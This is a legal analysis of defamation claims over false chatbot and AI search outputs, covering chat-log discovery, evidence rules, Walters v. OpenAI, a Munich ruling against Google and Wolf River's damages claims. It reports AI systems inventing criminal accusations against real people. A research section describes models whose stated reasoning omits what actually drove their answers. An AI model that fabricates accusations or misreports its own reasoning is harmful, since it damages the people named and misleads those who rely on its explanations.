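The Times litigation is the main precedent on access to chat logs, although it concerns copyright. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, described a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. The deleted chats might then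 be more likely than the rest to show users getting around the paywall. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, calling this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, so a new claimant cannot rely on it.

The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logged conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which OpenAI then refused to hand over in full. It proposed to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her orders in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). According to the National Law Review, Wang found that three safeguards protected users' privacy well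 enough: the reduction to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting use of the data. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

A claimant can cite these rulings to show that user privacy does not automatically bar access. The publishers could use a random sample of logs to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced millions of articles. Such a sample would be almost useless to the bookkeeper, who needs one particular conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs, a sample of 20 million would have a one in a thousand chance of including it. The publishers' sample also left out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over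 ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and the haulier may be one of those customers.

Removing identifying details is also a problem because it would remove the bookkeeper's name. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. The bookkeeper would want OpenAI to search for her name before masking anything, using the kind of targeted search that the publishers rejected. Since OpenAI proposed that kind of search, it would have some trouble arguing that a search for one name is unreasonable.

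OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no tool for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The News Plaintiffs allege that this was false because OpenAI had built search tools for its own tests and, soon after the Times sued, searched its API logs for the outputs attached to the complaint. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, some of them in breach of the preservation order, and that it lost or replaced about 10 per cent of the agreed sample. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining of routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). If the allegation about the API logs is true, a company can find a specific output when a claimant supplies its exact wording.

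The publishers had law firms, experts and two years of hearings, and as of early November 2026 they were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). For a bookkeeper who has lost one job, the haulier's own export is a far more realistic source.

### Getting the output admitted

To show that a document is genuine in US federal court, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The bookkeeper can provide that evidence by testifying that she saved the conversation herself.

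The company should not succeed in challenging a screenshot merely by saying that people can fake them. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites a 2019 appeal in which the court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. The committee also has a draft rule on fabricated evidence in reserve. Under that draft, a party alleging that an item is an AI-made fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

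A separate proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, covers evidence that the parties agree came from AI. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same content would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, as it would for a human expert's testimony.

Rule 707 would probably not affect the bookkeeper's main evidence, because she offers the output as a false statement that harmed her, not as an expert opinion. For the same reason, it is not hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 707 could matter if her lawyer used a second model to sort 3,000 answers into defamatory and harmless ones and offered the totals without an expert.

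Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The committee received more than 70 written comments, and most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. It now prefers a version limited to artificial intelligence. That version would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, and the party would have to give notice. The parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A conference with technical experts is set for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

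### Asking the model to explain itself

People who find a false claim often ask the chatbot where the claim came from. The reply may attribute it to faulty training data, describe a missing safeguard or give a figure for how many users saw it. Starbuck's complaint against Google relies on "admissions" of this kind, including the figure of 2.8 million recipients.

No US rule squarely prevents a witness from repeating such a reply in court, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out in a forthcoming article (abstract in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, so that courts would admit them only under the existing exceptions. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and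 nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Under either view, a chatbot's explanation of its own error needs more scrutiny than the error itself, because the bookkeeper offers the false claim to show that the system produced it but would be offering the explanation as true.

Research gives good reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek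 R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation inside the model. One part of the network computed the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated an explanation based on carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

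Models seem to have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey artificially activated a model's internal pattern for a particular concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but even a model with perfect access to its own workings could not report how many people had received an output, or whether an engineer had ignored a complaint, unless the company had given it that information.

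A chatbot's explanation is therefore useful mainly as a lead. If it names a web page, the lawyer can look for the page. If it includes a figure for the number of recipients, the lawyer can ask for the company's own count in discovery. Before spending money on either, the lawyer should paste the false output into several new conversations and ask for the explanation again, to see whether it stays the same.

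## Showing that someone received the statement and could believe it

A log of the haulier's query would prove that he received the embezzlement claim. The company could still argue that nobody should have believed it, because an on-screen notice warned that answers may be wrong. OpenAI won with that argument in Georgia in May 2025, but Google lost with a similar one in Munich a year later.

### Walters v. OpenAI

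Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun rights website, and in 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general and sent Riehl a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what he then asked ChatGPT.

Riehl began by pasting parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, and got an accurate summary. In a new conversation he gave only the link and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet, which was true of the version he was using. Riehl sent the link again without comment. This time the output included an apology, a statement that ChatGPT had reviewed the document, and a summary that accused the foundation's unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. Riehl sent the link a third time and asked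 whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT answered yes and named Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's for more than ten years, as the treasurer.

Riehl searched the web for the accusation and found nothing. The case number in the output led him to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked for news reports, the reply gave ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff as September 2021, long before the foundation sued. He phoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was invented. Riehl established this within about an hour and a half, according to the ABA Journal, and he never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each retyped the requests word for word, and neither got the accusation again.

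Riehl had also seen general warnings when he signed up and in the terms of use, which he accepted again that same day when he bought a subscription. Throughout the conversation, a line under the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists three grounds for the ruling, each enough to defeat the claim.

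In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. She pointed to the general disclaimers, the replies about internet access and the 2021 cutoff, and Riehl's earlier experience of "flat-out fictional" answers. Riehl also had the real complaint to compare with the output. She added that Riehl had not in fact believed the output.

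On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He argued that releasing a system known to produce fabricated information was negligent. Judge Cason replied that this rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how careful it was. She also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and had not shown actual malice.

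Walters agreed at his deposition that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Georgia courts can presume damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but Judge Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

### Could a reader believe it, and did this one?

Cason's first ground combines the question of whether a reasonable reader could take the output as fact with the question of whether Riehl did. The first depends on the wording, what else was on the screen and what such a reader would know, while the second depends on what Riehl thought that day. The answers can differ, since a gullible reader may believe an obvious joke and a reader with inside knowledge may recognize a convincing lie.

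Riehl's testimony about whether he could believe the statement was mixed. OpenAI quoted him as saying that he "knew something was off" and could not trust ChatGPT. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted the same deposition to argue the opposite. Riehl had called the accusation "very convincing" and testified, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." He asked his business partner what to do, and the partner agreed that the accusation could be true. Riehl testified that he did not know it was false until he spoke to Gottlieb.

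Both accounts could be accurate if they concern different lawsuits. Riehl knew from the start that the output did not describe the complaint he had sent, but by his own account he suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found a separate lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. The reply about internet access did not rule this out for him, because ChatGPT later answered that it could read the link.

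When a judge decides a case without a trial, she is supposed to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the losing side. Based on the testimony quoted in the two briefs, the weakest part of Cason's ruling appears to be her finding that Riehl did not believe the output. But the claim would probably have failed even if she had corrected that finding, because her finding about a reasonable reader did not depend on it and Walters lost nothing during those ninety minutes.

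The timing would matter more in the bookkeeper's case. Quinn Emanuel notes that the reasonable-reader standard in *Walters* allows "time for reflection". This helps explain why the court could count the reply about the 2021 cutoff, even though that reply came after the accusation. An employer with two good candidates may not spend ninety minutes reflecting, and could choose the other candidate without ever looking into the claim.

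The haulier may withdraw the offer even if he thinks there is only a one in five chance that the bookkeeper embezzled money, because the other candidate carries no such risk. Suspicion is then enough to cause the loss, though the company will say that a reader who merely suspects has not taken the output as fact. Jurisdictions differ on how much belief matters. OpenAI cited Georgia cases in which claims failed because no recipient believed the statement, whereas Delaware does not require belief. In England a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and Tedone, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, thinks that would be difficult if the only reader did not believe the claim.

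### How much a disclaimer should count

The law professor Eric Goldman points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are over. But in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he calls the suit terrible and thinks its weakness limits what anyone can learn from it.

Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" He also cited a Georgia decision under which calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person. OpenAI relied on cases where cautious wording had defeated a claim. Walters replied that the speakers in those cases had hedged the specific statement or given an opinion, while ChatGPT had presented the embezzlement allegation as fact, with a generic notice.

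That seems right about the line under the text box. The same line appeared below the accurate summary in Riehl's first conversation, so it could not help him tell which answer was accurate. ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link was much more useful, because it gave him a reason to distrust any summary of that document.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they are told. This argument supports the ruling as a whole better than it supports the treatment of disclaimers. A notice costs almost nothing, so a company that could escape liability with a notice alone would have less reason to spend money on accuracy. Cason's ruling on fault, however, also considered OpenAI's work to reduce errors.

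The better defence of the result is that the facts were unusual. Of the circumstances Cason relied on, only the general disclaimers would probably apply to the haulier. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how Google's AI summaries named a newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer in a 1970 case, after the paper had credited the illustrator for a drawing that accompanied its story. There too, an ordinary reader would have had no reason to doubt the claim apart from general disclaimers.

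Cason's decision does not bind other courts. A company that relies on it will also have to prove that the reader saw the warning, a point already in dispute in Keene's suit against Google. Tedone adds that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

### The Munich injunction

The Munich case concerned a publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes mainly books and magazines on technology and history. The facts come from the regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026).

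When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Google did not dispute this. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began by answering yes, the company was known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the company lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid and kept changing its name. The overview also included advice, such as not to pay unjustified demands. A second overview, on 26 January, included the further claim that the company billed customers for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls they could not remember.

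Both overviews associated the publishers with other firms to which they had no connection. Both cited as their source, with a link, a law firm's warning about one of those firms, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed. The overview made claims found on none of the linked pages and, unlike a list of links, it answered the user's question. It began with "yes", arranged its material under its own headings and gave advice. Google alone controlled the algorithms and could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The usual protection for search results did not apply, partly because people need search engines to use the internet but don't need AI summaries.

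At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but a speaker is still responsible for a false statement that listeners could disprove with research. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper front pages. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim, whatever the article inside says, because some people read only the headline. The judges found that the overview also made a complete claim and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

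The Munich court therefore did not decide what effect a clear warning inside the overview would have had. It also applied a different legal test, asking how an unbiased and sensible public would understand the words. Cason asked what a reasonable reader would think in the position of Riehl, a board member who had the complaint to hand. A claimant whose only known reader is an expert would do better under the Munich test, while one whose reader knew nothing about the subject might do well under either.

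#### Why the publishers did not have to prove a loss

The publishers wanted only an injunction, so they had to show an unlawful interference with their reputation and a risk that it would happen again. The accusation of fraud was enough to show interference because it was likely to do considerable damage to a company that sells subscriptions. The judgment contains no sales figures, no evidence from customers, and no discussion of whether any customer saw or believed the overview. To show that Google had displayed the text, the publishers produced emails from one man to another with the overviews attached, and a printout of a results page from a later search.

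The publishers also did not have to prove that every claim was false. Where a factual claim was seriously damaging, Google had to show that it was true, and reviews by unknown customers were not sufficient proof. The publishers lost on the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers' sworn statement had not addressed it.

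By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still found a risk of repetition, because the answers vary and Google could not rule out a return of the old ones. This variation helped the publishers here, although it also makes past outputs hard to prove. To claim damages, they would need evidence that customers had read the overviews and stayed away.

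Google planned to appeal and said in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors, according to So. No decision on an appeal appears to have followed, and a higher court may view AI summaries differently.

### Do readers notice warnings or open links?

The two courts made different assumptions about readers, some of which experiments can test. The evidence that people seldom check links is fairly consistent. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people using several chatbots, ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over one only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked one about 12 per cent of the time. Participants often accepted an answer without looking at its references, including on a system whose references were less accurate. If people treat AI Overviews the same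 way, most of those who read about Verlagshaus24 would never have opened the law firm's page and found that it concerned someone else.

Links can also make an answer more believable to people who do not open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on a sample representative of the US population. Participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average, but links and citations significantly raised their trust, even when the links were wrong or invented. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which 20 people used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, and participants did not feel a need to check them. Those who did check often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

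The form of the supporting material matters. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people engaged more with sources shown within the answer, for instance under a dropdown button, than with sources behind a link. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly, and those who got model-written explanations were less likely to detect its errors.

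There is less evidence about disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to each read about ten short paragraphs on finance, medicine or AI, and to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, 3.23 for those with one in small type at the end, 3.40 for those with one in bold at the end and 3.26 for those with one in a banner at the top. The placement made no statistically significant difference.

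People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12, nearly as high as people who had seen one, so the question cannot have measured influence very well. The study's sample was also small and highly educated. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy, an effect worth testing properly. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites some studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and others in which they had little effect on experienced users.

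These results support the Munich judges' view that ordinary readers tend not to check, but they do not show that Cason was wrong about Riehl, who did check. *When Should I Trust This?* also observes that much of the research uses general-knowledge or fact-checking questions. People may be more careful with an accusation against someone they know, or less willing to risk ignoring it.

### Evidence of receipt and belief

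The best evidence is usually a named person who read the output and can describe what happened next. Quinn Emanuel reports that Starbuck's complaint against Google mentions a mothers' group that relied on the chatbots' output when deciding whether to support his business projects. Google replied that he had identified no audience that relied on the outputs. Wolf River Electric can point to customers who cancelled. Such witnesses describe their beliefs months later, when they know the claim was false, so a friend may exaggerate how convinced he was, and an employer may deny that a chatbot fooled him. A company's lawyer will also ask whether the witness knew that chatbots make mistakes. Nearly everyone will say yes, so the claimant's lawyer should ask what the witness thought about this particular answer.

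The witness's log is more reliable than memory about what appeared on the screen, and it may preserve a warning that the witness has forgotten. Follow-up questions can also indicate whether the witness believed the output. If the haulier's next message was "Is it legal to withdraw an offer because of this?", he was taking the accusation seriously. "Are you sure?" would suggest doubt. Riehl's log contains his statement that the output was completely false, which helped OpenAI. But a log cannot show whether anybody read a long answer to the end or, if several employees share an account, which of them saw it.

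Messages that quote the output are useful evidence because people wrote them before there was a lawsuit. A text from the haulier to his business partner, "Did you know she was convicted of embezzlement?", would be good evidence that he received the output and believed it, and it would identify a second reader. But people also forward things because they are absurd. Riehl emailed Gottlieb screenshots on the day of the conversation and called the output a "crazy reply", a phrase OpenAI quoted against Walters. Even a sincere message proves only what its sender thought, so the claimant would need the partner's reply to know whether the partner believed the statement.

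If no reader has come forward, search data can at least suggest that some exist. Google bases autocomplete suggestions partly on what users have searched for, so the suggestion "Betrugsmasche" is some evidence that other people had typed it. That also counters the objection that the publishers made up a hostile question. A firm with a website may be able to see in Google's Search Console how often its pages appeared for a given search. Neither source shows whether an AI Overview appeared above the results, what it contained that day or whether anyone read it. Search numbers for a private person may be too small for Google to report. After press coverage of a dispute, the numbers may mostly reflect curiosity about it.

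A survey can provide evidence of what a hypothetical reasonable reader would believe. The bookkeeper's expert could show the haulier's conversation to 400 people, half with the notice under the text box and half without it, and ask whether they think the bookkeeper has a conviction. Suppose 140 of the 200 people who saw no notice say yes, as do 130 of the 200 who saw it. The difference is five percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 14, so the survey could not establish whether the notice had any effect. But 65 per cent of the people who saw the notice still believed the accusation, with an interval of about 58 to 72 per cent, which would help answer a company's claim that no reasonable reader could believe it.

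The company would object that the participants had nothing at stake and, unlike Riehl, had no chance to make a phone call. It could also argue that the reasonable reader is a legal standard and not whatever most people think. American judges usually decide whether a statement is capable of a defamatory meaning before a jury hears the case, and a judge who is sure of the answer may give the survey little weight. Even a well-designed survey of 400 strangers is not evidence that the haulier believed what he read.

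## Tying lost work, contracts or standing to a false statement

Even if the haulier believed that the bookkeeper was an embezzler, the bookkeeper has to show that she lost the job because of this belief, and what the job was worth. The most detailed attempt so far to prove such a loss probably comes from Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company suing Google in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC*.

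### A lawsuit that never happened

According to Wolf River Electric's complaint (2025), the company's employees noticed a false accusation in Google's search results around 2 September 2024. The complaint quotes an AI Overview stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including misleading promises about savings, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The attorney general has never sued Wolf River.

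The overview cited four sources, and the complaint compares each of them with the claim:

- A *Minnesota Star Tribune* article described homeowners who had paid hidden fees for solar panels. It did not report a lawsuit against Wolf River.
- A customer's review on Angie's List, a site for rating tradespeople, mentioned neither a lawsuit nor hidden fees.
- The attorney general's announcement of a real lawsuit in April 2022 listed ten parties, and Wolf River was not among them.
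- A local radio station's report of that lawsuit never mentioned Wolf River either.

When someone typed Wolf River's name, Google also suggested adding "lawsuit Minnesota settlement", and that search led to an overview that listed the company among those the attorney general had sued. According to the overview, his office had obtained judgments returning over $300,000 to consumers. Another overview dated the lawsuit to March 2024, when the attorney general had in fact sued four solar lenders. A notice that generative AI is experimental appeared only if the user clicked "Show more".

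### The customers who left

The complaint puts a price on work lost from four customers, all in March 2025.

| Date | Reason the customer gave | Price of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Online research showing that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Statements on Google about a lawsuit over sales tactics and hidden fees | $150,000 |
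| 11 March | "Several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office | $174,044 |

The $150,000 contract is the best evidence of the four. The customer raised Google's statements with Wolf River, the chief executive explained that they were false, and the customer cancelled anyway. Another customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of an overview, which is excellent proof that the customer saw it, but the complaint lists no dollar loss for that customer.

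Only two of the four customers in the table are said to have mentioned Google. But the attorney general was not suing Wolf River Electric, so nobody could have learned of such a suit from court records. A customer who repeats the accusation without mentioning Google probably got it from an overview or from someone who had read one. A customer who mentions only "lawsuits" is harder to link to an overview, because the search results that Wolf River attached to its complaint also listed a small-claims case that the company had brought.

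By March, people could also read the accusation on Reddit. A user had posted on 27 February that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and within a week Google was showing that comment among its ordinary search results. Wolf River alleges that such comments relied on Google. If so, Google may still be responsible for the damage they caused, because American law generally holds the original publisher liable for repetition it could have expected. But Wolf River would need evidence of where the Reddit user got the story.

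Google replied in April 2025 that it lacked the information to admit or deny that Wolf River had lost contracts. It also pleaded that Wolf River had failed to limit its losses.

### From $390,000 to $24.7 million

The work in the table comes to $390,124. In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its loss for 2024 at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. These figures come from a court ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, a post on a law professors' blog. The documented work is less than 2 per cent of the loss claimed for 2024, and none of it falls in that year.

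The four customers' work averaged about $97,500 each. Wolf River would have had to lose about 250 such customers to reach $24.7 million, or roughly one every working day of 2024. But Google began showing AI Overviews to all US users only in May 2024, and Wolf River says it discovered the accusation in September. If the accusation first appeared that month, the company would have had to lose about three such customers every working day for the rest of the year.

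Contract prices also overstate the loss. A company that doesn't install a solar system doesn't buy the panels or pay the installers, so damages for a lost contract normally cover only the profit. If Wolf River's profit margin were 20 per cent (an invented figure), the documented loss would be about $78,000, and losing $24.7 million in profit would take nearly 1,300 lost customers.

Wolf River may well have more evidence, since a plaintiff only has to give examples in a complaint. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancellations late in 2024 and that former customers said Google searches were the reason. Dated records of those conversations would help a great deal. So would copies of what Google displayed in 2024, because the printouts attached to the complaint mostly date from March 2025. The first overview quoted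 in the complaint cites the *Star Tribune* article, which Google's results date to 8 November 2024. If that date is right, the overview cannot be the text employees found in September.

The rest of the gap would have to come from people who read an overview and never called, from future losses, and from harm to reputation that the law presumes. The June estimate equals 4.5 to 8.5 years of losses at the rate claimed for 2024, so it may include several years of forecast losses. An amended complaint added four of the company's executives as claimants because overviews also contained accusations that named them, but it listed the same lost customers.

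The large demand did help Wolf River get the case returned to state court. Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025. A defendant has 30 days to do this after receiving a document that shows the case qualifies, and one condition is that more than $75,000 is at stake. Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that the letter claiming $24.7 million had started the 30 days in March, so Google was too late. He sent the case back to Minnesota state court, where Wolf River had filed it. No ruling on the merits or on damages appears to have followed.

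According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones of its kind because Wolf River seems to be a private company with evidence of real financial losses. The public evidence so far does seem to show that Wolf River lost money, but it is much weaker on how much.

### Ashley MacIsaac's concert

The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost one booking, and the cause was unusually clear. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert planned for December 2025 after seeing an AI Overview about him, and later apologised, according to press reports at the time. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026, as Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. He alleged that the overview falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and as listed on the national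 sex offender registry. He sought $1.5 million.

An apology from the organisation that cancelled is close to the best proof of cause a claimant could have, because it comes from the people who made the decision and was embarrassing for them to give. But one concert fee would presumably have made up only a small part of the $1.5 million. To recover the rest, MacIsaac would have needed evidence that promoters had quietly stopped calling, or a large award for harm to his reputation. Canadian courts presume such harm in libel cases.

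He discontinued the suit on 29 July 2026. Claimants do this when they settle, run out of money or change their minds, so it is little evidence of how strong his claim was.

### Evidence of cause, from strongest to weakest

The strongest evidence is usually testimony from whoever made the decision, because that person is best placed to say what they would have done without the output. The haulier, for example, could testify that he had already ordered the bookkeeper a desk. But people don't always know their own reasons, and they may give a respectable reason instead of the real one. A customer who couldn't get a loan might find it easier to blame Google. The company's lawyer will also ask what else the customer had read. The searches attached to Wolf River's complaint returned a rating of 2.9 out of 5 on Angie's List, a review about a damaged roof and a Reddit thread titled "Possible Devil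 Corp", along with better ratings elsewhere.

The next kind of evidence is messages written at the time, which are free of hindsight. American courts will often admit a customer's message as evidence of motive even if the customer doesn't testify. But these messages can mislead, because people who want to get out of a contract may give whichever reason ends the conversation fastest. A sales representative's note is weaker than the customer's own email, since the representative may have suggested the answer ("Was it the thing on Google?"). A firm that discovers a false output should ask every departing customer the same open question in writing and keep all the replies, including those that don't help its case. Wolf River discovered the overviews in September 2024, but the lost customers for whom it gives dates all left in the nine days up to 11 March 2025, the date on its summons, so Google's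 lawyers will surely ask about the six months in between.

Most customers never give a reason, but a comparison of sales or cancellations before and after the output appeared can still include them. Its weakness is that other things change too. US home solar installations fell by roughly 30 per cent in 2024, largely because of high interest rates and a change of policy in California. In February 2025 Wolf River publicly opposed two Minnesota bills that it believed would discourage people from going solar. The *Star Tribune* article on hidden fees is harder to deal with, because it mentions Wolf River, which one homeowner had contacted after hearing its radio advertisements, and appeared at about the time that sales staff were noticing cancellations. Comparing sales before and after that autumn could not separate the article's effect from that of the overviews.

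The comparison becomes much more convincing if cancellations fall after the company corrects the output, because few other causes would start and stop on the same dates as the false output.

A claimant can also compare itself with similar firms over the same period. This removes the effect of interest rates and anything else that affected the whole trade, but not the effect of bad press about the claimant alone. The solar companies that the attorney general did sue would be poor comparators for Wolf River because they had troubles of their own. If the expert is comparing sales, rivals that picked up Wolf River's lost customers would also be poor comparators, because their gains would make its loss look larger. The expert should choose the firms before seeing their figures.

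Expert valuation is the weakest evidence of cause, although a claimant will usually need it to value the loss. An accountant can calculate what 250 lost contracts were worth but can't tell from the accounts why the customers left. Many valuations assume that the whole shortfall came from the false statement. Some also add lost future profits to the fall in the value of the business, which counts the same money twice, because a business is worth roughly what people expect it to earn.

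Comparing groups of customers doesn't help the bookkeeper, who lost one job because of one man's decision. She needs the haulier's testimony or messages to show why she lost it, and then she can calculate her loss. Suppose the job paid $52,000 a year and she found another after four months at $46,000. If she would have stayed with the haulier for three years, she lost about $17,300 in the first four months and $16,000 over the next 32 months, for a total of about $33,300. The company would probably argue that she might have left sooner.

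### An invented example

A roofing firm signs 400 contracts a year, and normally 5 per cent of its customers cancel. The cancellation rate rises to 9 per cent in the year after a chatbot starts describing the firm as bankrupt. At similar firms, the rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent over the same period.

The firm had 36 cancellations in the second year, and its owner may want to claim for all of them. But 20 would have happened at the old rate, and the experience of similar firms suggests that another four came from whatever was troubling the trade. The excess is

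(9 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 3 percentage points,

and 3 per cent of 400 is 12 contracts.

If the average contract is worth $30,000 and the firm saves $22,000 in materials and wages when a customer cancels, it loses $8,000 on each lost contract, or $96,000 on 12. A claim for the full price of all 36 contracts would come to $1.08 million, more than eleven times as much.

Even the estimate of 12 is uncertain. If the similar firms signed 4,000 contracts in total in each year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the excess runs from about −3 to 27 contracts, so chance alone could explain it. An excess is still considerably more likely than not, but the chatbot company's expert will point out that it is not statistically significant. Emails from eight or ten customers who mention the bankruptcy would make the estimate far more believable.

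The estimate also holds only if no other event affected this firm alone. If a local newspaper had published a story about the firm's leaking roofs in the same month, some of the 12 customers might have left because of that story.

### When the law presumes harm

A claimant doesn't always need this kind of proof. Many US states treat certain accusations as so obviously damaging that a court can presume harm to reputation (*defamation per se*). The usual categories are serious crime, misconduct in one's trade or profession, sexual misconduct and having a "loathsome" disease. A false statement that a bookkeeper was convicted of embezzlement should easily qualify, because it is both an accusation of crime and an attack on her professional honesty. According to Bot Mutiny, the only count in James Keene's amended complaint against Google is defamation per se, so he may not have to find anyone who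 stopped dealing with him.

For other statements, a claimant generally has to prove *special damages*, meaning a specific financial loss. Suppose an output falsely names the bookkeeper as the accountant of a restaurant. This would damage her reputation among readers who know that the restaurant launders money, though it would sound harmless to others. She might have to show that a client left because of the statement.

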